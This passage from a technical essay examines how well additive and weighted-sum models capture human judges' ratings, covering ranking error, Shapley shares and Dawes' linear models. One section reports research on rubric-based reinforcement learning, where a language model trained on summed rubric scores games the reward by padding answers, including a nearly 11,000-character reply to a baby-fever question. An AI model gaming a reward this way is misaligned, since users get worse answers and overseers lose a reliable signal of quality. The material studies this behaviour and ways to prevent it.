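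But the constant factor is large. A mean squared error of 1/18,432 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.07 points on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Guessing at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, has a mean squared error of at least 1/12 for any judge, 1,536 times as much. The proposition therefore doesn't show that any judge makes these models predict badly in the everyday sense.

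A lower bound can be small just because the proof is crude, so it is worth checking how well one can fit the judge in the proof. A GAM without any products does very well. Give the soundness levels the values 0, 10, 28 and 55, and the contribution levels the values 0, 20, 34 and 100. The totals are:

| | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness 1 | 0 | 20 | 34 | 100 |
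| Soundness 2 | 10 | 30 | 44 | 110 |
| Soundness 3 | 28 | 48 | 62 | 128 |
| Soundness 4 | 55 | 75 | 89 | 155 |

The totals from these curves put the ratings in the right order with two exceptions. Ratings 2 and 3 are the wrong way round (totals 20 and 10), and so are 10 and 11 (totals 75 and 62). A link with a flat stretch across each pair predicts 2.5 for the first pair and 10.5 for the second, and gets the other twelve ratings exactly right. The mean squared error is 1/2,304, a typical error of 0.02, and the GAM explains 99.6% of the variance, compared with 88% for the best additive model without a link. The same curves work on finer scales made of equal blocks. So this judge is close to a GAM, and a better proof could at most double the figure of 1/4,608.

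The example also isn't evidence against models with free surfaces. The judge's ratings depend on only two criteria, however many the form contains, so a free pairwise model needs just one surface to fit them exactly. The free pairwise model could fail on a different judge, as it does on the tribes function, but Proposition 4.1 doesn't provide such a judge.

Other judges might be much harder for a product-interaction model to fit than the one in the proof. With only two criteria, though, some GAM can fit any isotonic judge whose ratings lie between 0 and 1 with a mean squared error of at most 1/16. For each level of soundness $x_1$, let $c(x_1)$ be the lowest contribution at which the rating reaches 1/2, or a value just above the top of the scale if no contribution is enough. Since $c(x_1)$ never rises as soundness improves, the GAM can use $-c(x_1)$ as its soundness curve and the contribution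 score $x_2$ as its other curve. It predicts 3/4 when the total $x_2 - c(x_1)$ is zero or more and 1/4 otherwise. Ratings of at least 1/2 then get a prediction of 3/4 and lower ones get 1/4, so no prediction is off by more than 1/4.

The worst-case typical error for two criteria thus lies between 0.007 and 0.25. With many criteria, a GAM's typical error can exceed 0.25, because large tribes push it towards 0.5.

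## What goes wrong when the model ranks or chooses?

Many people who fit a model of judgement want to rank items or choose the best one. For these purposes, prediction errors do no harm if they leave the order unchanged, but a model that is accurate on average can still lead to bad choices.

### Right order, wrong values

The previous section's judge scores an item 1 if it meets both of two criteria and 0 otherwise. The best additive model of this judge predicts 3/4 for items that meet both criteria, 1/4 for items that meet one and −1/4 for items that meet neither. The model still ranks every acceptable item above every unacceptable one. But it also ranks items that meet one criterion above items that meet neither, whereas the judge scores both kinds 0. This error doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to find acceptable items.

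The values of the model's scores matter when someone adds them up, averages them or weighs them against costs. The model raises an item's score by 1/2 for each criterion the item meets, while the judge adds nothing for the first and 1 for the second. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with two faults each and time for ten repairs, and its customer accepts a machine only if both faults are fixed. The model predicts a total gain of 5 whether the workshop repairs one fault on every machine or both faults on five machines. The customer accepts no machines in the first case and five in the second.

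When repairs cost money, following the model can lead to both wasted repairs and missed ones. Suppose an accepted machine is worth 1. If a repair costs 0.4, repairing one fault is worthwhile according to the model even when the other will remain, so the 0.4 is wasted. If a repair costs 0.7, repairing a machine's last fault is not worthwhile according to the model, even though the customer would accept the machine once it was repaired.

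Averages go wrong in the same way. If half of one supplier's machines are perfect and half have both faults, the model gives that supplier an average of 1/4. A supplier whose machines all have exactly one fault gets the same average. The customer would accept half of the first supplier's machines and none of the second's.

### How many pairs a GAM can misorder

A link can correct the values for this judge, but some judges rank items in an order that no GAM can reproduce. Kitch and Shah use a version of the Kendall tau distance to measure how much of the order a model gets wrong. For every pair of different score combinations, they give the model a penalty of 1 if it reverses the judge's order, 1/2 if it ties two combinations that the judge ranks differently, and 0 otherwise. The distance is the average penalty. Without the penalty for ties, a model that gave every item the same score would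 count as perfect. With it, such a model has a distance of 1/2 if the judge has no ties, which is also the average distance for a random order.

They prove in Proposition 4.2 that there is a constant $C > 0$ such that, for any number of criteria $d \ge 2$ and any number of levels $m \ge 3$, some isotonic judge is at a distance of at least $C$ from every GAM. The proof starts from the three-by-three table that violates double cancellation and extends it to longer scales with equal blocks, as in the proof of Proposition 4.1. With two criteria and three blocks per scale, the large table contains $m^2/9$ copies of the small one.

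A GAM has to tie or reverse at least one pair in each copy, but this guarantees only about $m^2/9$ errors among roughly $m^4/2$ pairs, a share that shrinks to zero as the scale gets finer. Kitch and Shah therefore add a tiny amount to every rating, different for each copy and always less than the gap of 0.1 between blocks. The judge then has no ties, and the GAM also has to make an error between every two copies.

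To see why, call the copy with the larger added amount the upper copy and the other the lower copy. In the upper copy, the GAM must tie or reverse one of the three comparisons that violate double cancellation. Suppose it's the comparison between the items rated 0.2 and 0.3. In the judge's order, the lower copy's 0.3 item falls between these two:

$$0.2 + \text{larger amount} < 0.3 + \text{smaller amount} < 0.3 + \text{larger amount}.$$

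The GAM scores the first of these three items at least as high as the last. It must therefore either reverse a pair that includes the middle item, which costs 1, or give all three the same score. In that case the middle item is in two ties, which cost 1/2 each. The two copies thus cost at least 1 between them, and the same reasoning works for the other two comparisons. (Kitch and Shah's own proof relies here on a lemma that fails for links with flat stretches, but the total comes out the same.)

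With $L = m^2/9$ copies, there are $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of copies that cost at least 1 each, and each copy costs at least 1/2 internally. The sum is $L^2/2 = m^4/162$. Dividing by the $m^4/2$ pairs gives 1/81, so the proof guarantees that a GAM misorders about 1.2% of pairs. On a nine-point scale, for example, it guarantees a charge of 40.5 over 3,240 pairs. Further criteria leave the share unchanged, because they affect only the tiny amounts. (If the number of levels isn't divisible by three, the guaranteed share can be smaller.)

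Kitch and Shah say this ranking error is of the same order as that of random guessing, but as with Proposition 4.1, that is true only up to a constant factor, here about 40. An additive model can reproduce the ranking of the judge in the proof fairly well. One such model gives the three blocks of one criterion the values 0, 10 and 28 and those of the other 0, 20 and 34, with curves that rise slightly within each block. It reverses only the pairs between the blocks rated 0.2 and 0.3, about 2.5% of all pairs, so the best GAM for this judge misorders between 1.2% and 2.5% of pairs.

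Those errors may also make no difference to which papers a conference accepts. If it accepted the best third of all combinations, it would accept exactly the same papers under the model as under the judge, because every reversed pair is well below the cut-off. The Kendall distance counts all pairs equally, so its size doesn't determine whether the model chooses well at the top.

### Choosing one item

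If one item is at least as good as the rest on every criterion, no isotonic model can score another item above it. Choosing is harder when the items have different strengths. Suppose three job candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two skills, and the employer judges each by their weaker skill. The employer values them at 0, 0 and 0.45 and hires the third.

A linear model scores the three candidates $a_1$, $a_2$ and $0.45(a_1 + a_2)$, plus the same constant. The larger of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is at least half of their sum, so the third candidate can't come first if the weights are positive. Negative weights can put the third candidate first, but the model would then rank someone with no skills even higher. A weighted sum with positive weights never ranks a balanced item first if it lies below the straight line between two specialists, however much the judge cares about balance.

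An additive model can solve this problem by applying a curve to each score. If we add the square roots of the scores, the specialists get 1 each and the third candidate gets 1.34. A candidate with (0.2, 0.2) would still lose with square roots, with a total of 0.89, but would win with fourth roots, with 1.34. An additive model can reproduce any single choice, provided that no other item matches or beats the chosen one on every criterion. If each curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the chosen item's score, only that item gets 1 on every criterion. An additive model can therefore be forced into a wrong choice only when it has to use the same curves for several choices, as with the comparisons that violate double cancellation.

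However, the curves that fit best on average may not be the ones that choose best. For the weakest-criterion judge, with both scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the additive model with the smallest mean squared error is

$$g(x) = x_1 - \tfrac12x_1^2 + x_2 - \tfrac12x_2^2 - \tfrac13.$$

| Candidate | Judge's value | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.17 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
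| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The model correctly ranks (0.45, 0.45) above the specialist, but it wrongly ranks the specialist above (0.25, 0.25). Choosing the specialist over (0.25, 0.25) results in a loss of 0.25, more than twice the model's typical error of 0.11.

### Why the top item is a hard test

The item with the highest prediction may be at the top because it is good, because the model overrates it, or both. Suppose 99 of 100 candidates are worth 0.6 and get a prediction of exactly 0.6, while the last is worth 0.4 but gets a prediction of 0.7. The model's typical error is only 0.03, but an employer who hires the top candidate always gets the overrated one, who is worth 0.2 less than any of the others. The problem tends to get worse as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate.

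The loss depends on the model's largest error rather than its average error. If no prediction is off by more than $e$, then

$$f(\text{chosen}) \ge g(\text{chosen}) - e \ge g(\text{best}) - e \ge f(\text{best}) - 2e,$$

where $f$ is the judge's value and $g$ the prediction. The middle step holds because the chosen item has the highest prediction. The loss reaches $2e$ when the model overrates the chosen item by $e$ and underrates the best one by $e$. It is often smaller. The additive model of the weakest-criterion judge has a largest error of 1/3, which would allow a loss of 2/3, but choosing by this model never costs more than 0.29.

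This bound assumes that someone already has a model whose largest error is $e$. Finding one can be hard, as Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) show in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. They consider a learner who must find a good option among very many. Each option has $d$ known features, and its value lies within $\varepsilon$ of some weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights but can ask for the exact value of any option.

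A learner who measures at most $4d\log\log d + 16$ well-chosen options, however many there are in total, can find one whose value is within about

$$2\varepsilon\big(1 + \sqrt{2d}\big)$$

of the best. The square root comes from fitting the weights. Each measured value can deviate from the weighted sum by up to $\varepsilon$, and least squares carries these deviations into the weights. For an option that the learner hasn't measured, the resulting errors can add up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$. The option's own deviation adds another $\varepsilon$, and choosing the highest prediction doubles the total, as before.

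An additive model counts as linear here because each level of each criterion can have its own yes-or-no feature. For the hotel form, it has 25 free parameters, so the learner would need to measure about 133 of the 15,625 combinations, and the guarantee would be about $16\varepsilon$. The free pairwise model has 265 parameters and a guarantee of about $48\varepsilon$. Its $\varepsilon$ is smaller because it can represent more judges, but the guarantee improves only if $\varepsilon$ is less than about a third of the additive model's.

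Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of features, no method can do much better at a reasonable cost. To guarantee a loss below $\delta$, where $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, a learner may need at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\right)$$

measurements on average. With 1,000 features and $\delta = 2\varepsilon$, that is more than ten trillion. With 25 features the formula gives less than two, so it says almost nothing about an ordinary rating form. The hard cases also have features that point in nearly perpendicular directions in a space of many dimensions, and a few ordered criteria needn't produce anything like that.

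This penalty appears only when the learner has to be right about the option it picks, not when it predicts on average. If the learner fits the weights to enough random options and then predicts for others drawn in the same way, the mean squared error falls to the order of $\varepsilon^2$, with no factor of $d$.

### When a sum of criteria becomes a training target

Engineers have recently begun to train language models with sums of criterion scores as targets. For questions with no checkable answer, they write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. The language model writes several answers, a second model (the grader) marks which criteria each answer meets, and a formula combines the marks into a single *reward*. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely. This resembles repeatedly choosing the top item, except that the model being trained also learns to write new answers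 that score higher.

The usual formula is a weighted sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, and counts avoiding a listed fault as meeting a criterion. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that answers that meet quite different criteria can get the same reward. They propose using a two-parameter item response model to estimate how well each criterion separates good answers from bad ones. In such a model the evidence about quality is still a weighted sum of the marks on each criterion, so their method changes the weights but adds no interactions.

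Rubric writers often intend some criteria as vetoes. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define essential criteria as facts or safety checks whose "omission invalidates the response". When scores are summed, missing an essential criterion only loses points, which other criteria can make up. Suppose a patient describes an emergency, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising them to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor items. An answer that advises calling an ambulance and covers three minor items gets 8 points, while one that covers nine minor items but never mentions an ambulance gets 9.

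Several recent methods therefore combine the sum with a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the sum by zero if an answer violates any rule against gaming the rubric, and cites 2025 work by Huang and colleagues as an earlier example. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else.

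Other methods confine the effect of a failure to part of the score. *RUBAS* (2026), on AI agent safety, gives a penalty score on one dimension of the rubric when an agent breaks a strict rule. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the score on each criterion according to the criteria it depends on. *MetaRubric* (2026) computes the reward as a weighted sum, then clips it, caps it and multiplies it by a quality score, so extra points eventually stop raising the reward.

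### Does the way of combining criteria matter in training?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest measured comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. They measured *coverage*, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

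| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points but more than halved appropriateness. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall score recovered a little more. Shortening the answers was not enough to restore appropriateness. A model still trained on the sum, but with answers 42% shorter, reached only 27.1.

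The explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is that a sum pays the same for easy criteria as for hard ones of equal weight. Suppose the model gets the main medical decision right 10% of the time and mentions drinking water 50% of the time, and each is worth one point. Under a sum, making either more likely by some amount raises the expected reward equally, and the reminder about water is much easier to learn. If the two form a group worth two points, the expected reward is

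$$2 \times p_{\text{decision}} \times p_{\text{water}},$$

assuming that the model meets the two criteria independently. Raising $p_{\text{water}}$ now pays $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ per unit, while raising $p_{\text{decision}}$ pays $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered both rewards by less than one point, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed them. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by removing the reward for padding, since it hardly increases the penalty for leaving out important content.

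This is good evidence that the way of combining criteria matters, but it doesn't show that vetoes are the best way. A related method that also rewrites each group of criteria scored 36.8 with all-or-nothing credit and 36.3 with partial credit, which is no real difference. All the alternatives to the sum also stayed far below the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this gap to the reward still adding up the groups. That can't be the main reason, because a version with a single group, where there is nothing to add, scored only 36.9.

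The effect also depends on the subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, changing how the reward combined the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Language models did all the grading, so the results depend on how well they applied the physicians' criteria.

A heavy enough weight on the essential criterion can imitate a veto, as the first section showed, but not when all the answers fail. This kind of training compares several answers to the same question, eight in this experiment. If all eight miss the main decision, a weighted sum still gives the highest reward to the one with the most padding, whatever the weight on the decision. A veto gives all eight the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. That is safer but wasteful. In the version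 with a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards.

Comparisons that involve no training show smaller differences. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares five methods of turning rubric marks into a ranking of answers. On one dataset, with the larger of two language models, the methods ordered 88.7% to 94.0% of pairs correctly and found the top answer in 87.5% to 92.7% of cases, but they got the whole order right in only 17% to 42% of cases.

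*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the grader's marks fixed and varied how the marks were weighted and whether they were combined in a hierarchy. Neither change helped consistently. This is consistent with the medical results, where different weights didn't help either. If each level of the hierarchy takes a weighted average, the total is still a weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't test a veto. Also, unlike the medical answers, these didn't come from a model trained to exploit the formula that scored them. A sum that overrates padded answers does little harm when few answers are padded, but training a model on that sum produces more of them.

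## Can the fitted weights be read as what the judge cares about?

People often fit a weighted sum to learn a judge's priorities rather than to predict or rank anything. If contribution gets twice the weight of presentation, they conclude that the judge cares twice as much about contribution. That is a fair reading if the judge uses a weighted sum. Otherwise, the weights also depend on which items the judge saw.

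### One judge, two sets of weights

*Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (White, 1980) treats least squares as a way to approximate a function whose form is unknown. The best approximation follows the judge's rule most closely where items are most common. Suppose a hotel guest's rating rises by one star for each point that service improves from 1 to 3, and then stops rising. The fitted weight on service is 1 in a sample of cheap hotels with service scores from 1 to 3, and 0 in a sample of luxury hotels with scores from 3 to 5, even though the guest used the same rule in both.

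According to *Models as Approximations II* (2016), the fitted weights depend on how the criterion scores are distributed if and only if the true rule is not a weighted sum. Two studies with the same criteria, overall score and model can therefore find different weights without contradicting each other, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out. Statisticians usually ignore the distribution of the criterion scores when they interpret a regression, but *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) argues that this is justified only when the model is correct.

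An additive model solves the problem for the hotel guest, because its curve for service can flatten at 3, but not for a judge whose criteria interact. For the weakest-criterion judge, the slope of the first criterion's curve at any given score is the share of items whose second score is higher (if the two vary independently). The first criterion therefore seems to matter over most of its range if most items have high second scores, and hardly to matter if most have low ones.

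### How the counts enter the weights

With two yes-or-no criteria, we can work out exactly how the sample affects the weights. Let $f_{10}$ be the judge's score for an item that meets only the first criterion, and let $N_{10}$ be the number of such items. We fit $b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ by least squares, and let $e_{10}$ be the judge's score minus the model's prediction for these items. We use the same notation for the other three combinations.

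Least squares makes these errors add up to zero over all items, over the items that meet the first criterion, and over the items that meet the second:

$$N_{11}e_{11} + N_{10}e_{10} + N_{01}e_{01} + N_{00}e_{00} = 0,$$
$$N_{11}e_{11} + N_{10}e_{10} = 0, \qquad N_{11}e_{11} + N_{01}e_{01} = 0.$$

So there is a number $k$ such that

$$e_{11} = \frac{k}{N_{11}}, \quad e_{10} = -\frac{k}{N_{10}}, \quad e_{01} = -\frac{k}{N_{01}}, \quad e_{00} = \frac{k}{N_{00}}.$$

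The model is most accurate for the commonest combination. To find $k$, let $D = f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00}$ be the judge's interaction. The same combination of the model's predictions is zero, because the model has no interaction, so the errors must account for all of $D$:

$$D = e_{11} - e_{10} - e_{01} + e_{00} = kR, \qquad R = \frac1{N_{11}} + \frac1{N_{10}} + \frac1{N_{01}} + \frac1{N_{00}}.$$

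The difference between the weights is the difference between the predictions for the two half-met cases, which are $f_{10} + k/N_{10}$ and $f_{01} + k/N_{01}$. Hence

$$a_1 - a_2 = f_{10} - f_{01} + \frac{D}{R}\left(\frac1{N_{10}} - \frac1{N_{01}}\right).$$

The first part, $f_{10} - f_{01}$, describes the judge. The rest depends on the sample, and it is zero only if there is no interaction or if the two cases in which only one condition is met are equally common.

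Consider a judge who requires both criteria and treats them exactly alike:

| Criteria met | Items | Judge | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 1 | 7/9 |
| First only | 200 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Second only | 50 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | −2/9 |

Here $D$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.045, so the weights differ by $(0.005 - 0.02)/0.045 = -1/3$. The fitted weights are 1/3 for the first criterion and 2/3 for the second. The first criterion gets less weight because 200 items in the sample meet it and still score 0, while only 50 items meet the second and still score 0.

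If we swap the 200 and the 50, the weights swap too. A thousand times as many items in the same proportions would leave the weights at 1/3 and 2/3 with much smaller standard errors, so the analyst would only become more confident that the judge favours the second criterion.

Learning the link from the data doesn't show how much the judge cares about each feature either. Weights of 1 and 1 with a cut-off at 2 reproduce this judge's decisions perfectly, but so do weights of 1 and 10 with a cut-off at 11.

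### Weights in the wrong order

The sample can also hide or reverse a real preference. Suppose the judge gives 1/4 to items that meet only the first criterion, 0 to items that meet only the second, 1 for both and 0 for neither. This judge clearly values the first criterion more when it stands alone. With the counts in the table, however, both weights come out at 1/2. If only 20 items meet just the second criterion, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, in the wrong order. (The order can reverse only if the interaction is larger than the judge's true preference. Here they are 3/4 and 1/4.)

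Kitch and Shah prove that for some isotonic judges and some samples, least squares gives the larger weight to the criterion that the judge values less (Proposition 4.3(a)). They also prove that the weights can differ even when the judge treats the criteria symmetrically (Proposition 4.3(b)). The overall scores in the proposition contain no noise, so measurement error doesn't cause these mistakes.

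The example for part (a) combines the judge who gives 1/4 for the first criterion alone with a sample in which no item meets only the second. The fitted weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the model fits every item in the sample perfectly. No check of the fit could reveal the mistake, because the sample lacks the one combination that would expose it.

Kitch and Shah fit the weighted sum without a constant, whereas most analysts include one. Leaving out the constant changes the numbers but not the conclusion. For the judge in the table, it gives weights of 1/7 and 4/7.

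### Did experts really weigh feasibility more?

Kitch and Shah apply their proposition to the study of robotic arm designs mentioned earlier. For that study, *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023) recruited 374 evaluators to rate 101 arm designs for Astrobee, a free-flying robot that NASA uses on its space station. Each evaluator scored ten randomly assigned designs. The researchers regressed the quality scores on the feasibility and novelty scores and compared the weights between groups.

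Evaluators with robotics expertise gave feasibility 28% more weight and novelty 23% less than evaluators without it. Aerospace expertise made a similar difference (29% more and about 30% less). Lane and colleagues concluded that experts in a single field prefer feasible designs to novel ones, and that this preference is weaker among people with expertise in both fields. The second conclusion has less support. The coefficient behind it shows that the two kinds of expertise together raised the weight on feasibility by less than the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't directly compare people who have both with experts in one field. It also rests on only about nine people.

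Kitch and Shah describe this finding backwards, as if experts in one field had put more weight on novelty, but their objection applies in either direction. Two groups with the same priorities could have different fitted weights, and the group that seems to care less about novelty might care more.

Random assignment doesn't rule this out. It gave the groups similar designs, but the regression uses the evaluators' own scores, and experts in either field scored feasibility about 0.4 points lower. Suppose everyone calls a design good only if it is both feasible and novel. Outsiders judging 400 designs find 100 in each of the four combinations, so both of their weights are 1/2. Experts apply a stricter standard of feasibility and find only 50 feasible and novel designs, 50 that are only feasible, 150 that are only novel and 150 that are neither. Their weight on feasibility is still 1/2, but their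 weight on novelty is 1/4. Experts would seem to care less about novelty just because they found fewer designs feasible, and novelty makes a difference only for feasible designs.

The actual difference in strictness was much smaller. If quality were proportional to feasibility times novelty, and the two scores varied independently, the weight on novelty would be proportional to the average feasibility score. Lane and colleagues estimated that the experts' feasibility scores were 8% to 9% lower, so the weight on novelty would fall by the same percentage. That is about a third of the fall they found, and it would not explain the higher weight on feasibility. A sharper interaction or correlated scores could produce a larger distortion.

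Proposition 4.3 therefore describes an error that could have occurred in this study, but Kitch and Shah don't show that it did. They would have to show that the evaluators' judgements contain an interaction large enough to cause it, given how often each group used each combination of scores. When they fitted their flexible procedure to all 3,850 evaluations, it predicted new quality ratings no better than linear regression (a mean squared error of 0.893 for both). This is some evidence against a large interaction, though the sample is small.

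An interaction is plausible in judgements of this kind. Krieger and Nanda's *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (2021) studied how evaluators at a large pharmaceutical company divided hypothetical money among early-stage projects. The evaluators penalised projects they had scored high on some attributes and low on others, compared with projects they had scored more evenly. However, diminishing returns on each attribute could also lead them to favour even scores, without any interaction.

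Lane and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on fitted weights. When evaluators with both kinds of expertise explained their feasibility scores, nearly half of what they wrote was about the design as a whole, a larger share than for evaluators with only one kind. This suggests that the groups attended to different things, but it doesn't show how they weighed feasibility against novelty.

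### Effects at stated levels

A fitted weight is an average of effects that one could report separately. In the case of two yes-or-no criteria, the derivation above gives

$$a_1 = (1-s)(f_{10} - f_{00}) + s(f_{11} - f_{01}), \qquad s = \frac{1/N_{10} + 1/N_{00}}{R}.$$

The first bracket is the effect of the first criterion when an item fails the second, and the other bracket is its effect when the item meets the second. Only $s$ depends on the sample. For the judge who requires both criteria, the two effects are 0 and 1, and $s$ is 1/3. The second criterion also has effects of 0 and 1, and its weight is larger only because its share is 2/3. If we report the effects instead of the weights, we can see that the judge treats the criteria symmetrically, in any sample that contains all four combinations.

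Kitch and Shah report effects in this way for hotels and for ICLR papers, and found that an extra point is worth more to a strong paper. But this method can produce too many effects to interpret one by one. The ICLR form has three criteria, with three steps on each and 16 combinations of scores on the other two, which makes 144 effects. Six criteria with five levels each would make 75,000. An analyst has to choose a few settings or average over groups of them, and an average again depends on the weight given to each setting.

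Some combinations also never occur in the data. For these, Kitch and Shah's procedure uses the midpoint of the range that the isotonic assumption allows. Any effect that involves one is therefore partly a guess, and it should be left out of graphs or marked, as Kitch and Shah do for ICLR 2024.

### Shares of predictive power

For a single number per criterion, Kitch and Shah use the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it. Here the gain is better prediction. They fit one function to each subset $S$ of the criteria and let $v(S)$ be minus its prediction error on new reviews. The Shapley value of criterion $i$ is the average improvement from adding it, over all the orders in which one could add the $d$ criteria:

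$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The values add up to the total improvement over always predicting the mean rating, so each criterion has a percentage share of that improvement. In the ICLR 2026 reviews, contribution had the largest share, 47%, followed by soundness and then presentation. The 2025 reviews gave similar results.

These shares don't assume a weighted sum, but they still depend on the sample. For the judge who requires both criteria, with the counts in the table, the first criterion alone explains 1/7 of the variance in the judge's scores, the second alone explains 4/7, and both together explain all of it. The first criterion therefore explains an extra 1/7 if it is added to the model first and 3/7 if it is added second, an average of 2/7. The second explains an extra 4/7 or 6/7, an average of 5/7. The shares are 29%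 and 71%, although the judge treats the criteria alike and the fitted function is exactly right. A criterion on which every item gets the same score has a share of zero, even if the judge would reject any item that failed it.

Correlated criteria make the shares even harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer's rating depends only on soundness, but each paper's presentation score equals its soundness score. Either criterion then predicts the rating perfectly and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 50%. If the two scores are instead linearly related with a correlation of 0.7, presentation still gets a share of about 25%. Kitch and Shah note that, conversely, a criterion can have a low share because it is highly correlated with the others.

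The 47% for contribution therefore has several possible explanations. Reviewers may care most about contribution, or its scores may vary more than the others. Some reviewers might also choose an overall rating first and then a contribution score to match, in which case contribution would predict the rating well without being a reason for it. An author deciding whether to rewrite a paper or run more experiments needs to know how much an extra point on each criterion would add to the rating, given the paper's current scores, and a Shapley share doesn't measure that.

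## When is the additive assumption harmless?

Weighted sums have a long record of predicting well, often better than the experts they replace. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists used that record to build a general defence of linear models. Part of the defence doesn't address how people make judgements, but it also helps identify when leaving out an interaction does little harm.

### The case for adding things up

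In 1961, Yntema and Torgerson had people learn to estimate the value of ellipses. Each ellipse had a size $i$, an eccentricity $j$ and a greyness $k$, and the experimenters computed its value as $ij + jk + ik$. The formula consists entirely of interactions, yet a weighted sum of the three scores explained 94% of the variance in the values. People who had seen the right answer after every trial gave estimates that had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values, compared with 0.97 for the equally weighted sum.

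Yntema and Torgerson argued that an additive model will fit very well whenever higher scores are always better, no matter how strongly the criteria interact. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared their experiment with four studies of real outcomes, which he and Corrigan had analysed together in 1974. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

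| What the judges predicted | Judges | Sum fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
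| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists predicted the diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients from 11 personality-test scores. In the next two, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 psychology students from ten facts about each. In the fourth, an admissions committee made the ratings, which could be compared with later faculty ratings for only 23 students.

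For the second column of numbers, researchers regressed the judges' own predictions on the criteria and used the fitted formula in place of the judge. The formula beat the judges it came from in all five studies. In 1971, Dawes had attributed this to the formula keeping a judge's valid principles and dropping the effects of headaches, boredom and fatigue. He then had an assistant generate 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only their signs. On average, these did about as well as the judges' weights, and clearly better in two studies. Dawes withdrew his explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

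Random weights work because different weighted sums of the same criteria mostly agree. Take two standardised criteria with correlation $\rho$, and suppose the right sum is $x_1 + 2x_2$ but someone uses $2x_1 + x_2$. The two sums have a correlation of

$$\frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}.$$

That is 0.80 if the criteria are uncorrelated and 0.93 if their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5. It drops to 0.50 if $\rho$ is −0.5, so the argument requires criteria that aren't negatively correlated.

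Dawes also requires each criterion to have a *conditionally monotone* relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher score predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are. He thought experts were good at finding such criteria and poor at combining them. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

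Fitted weights also need enough data. Dawes put the minimum at 15 to 20 observations per criterion, below which equal weights predict new cases better. The table fits this rule. Equal weights predicted better than regression for the students' grades, which had nine observations per criterion, while regression predicted much better for the diagnoses, which had 78.

### Why interactions often disappear into the sum

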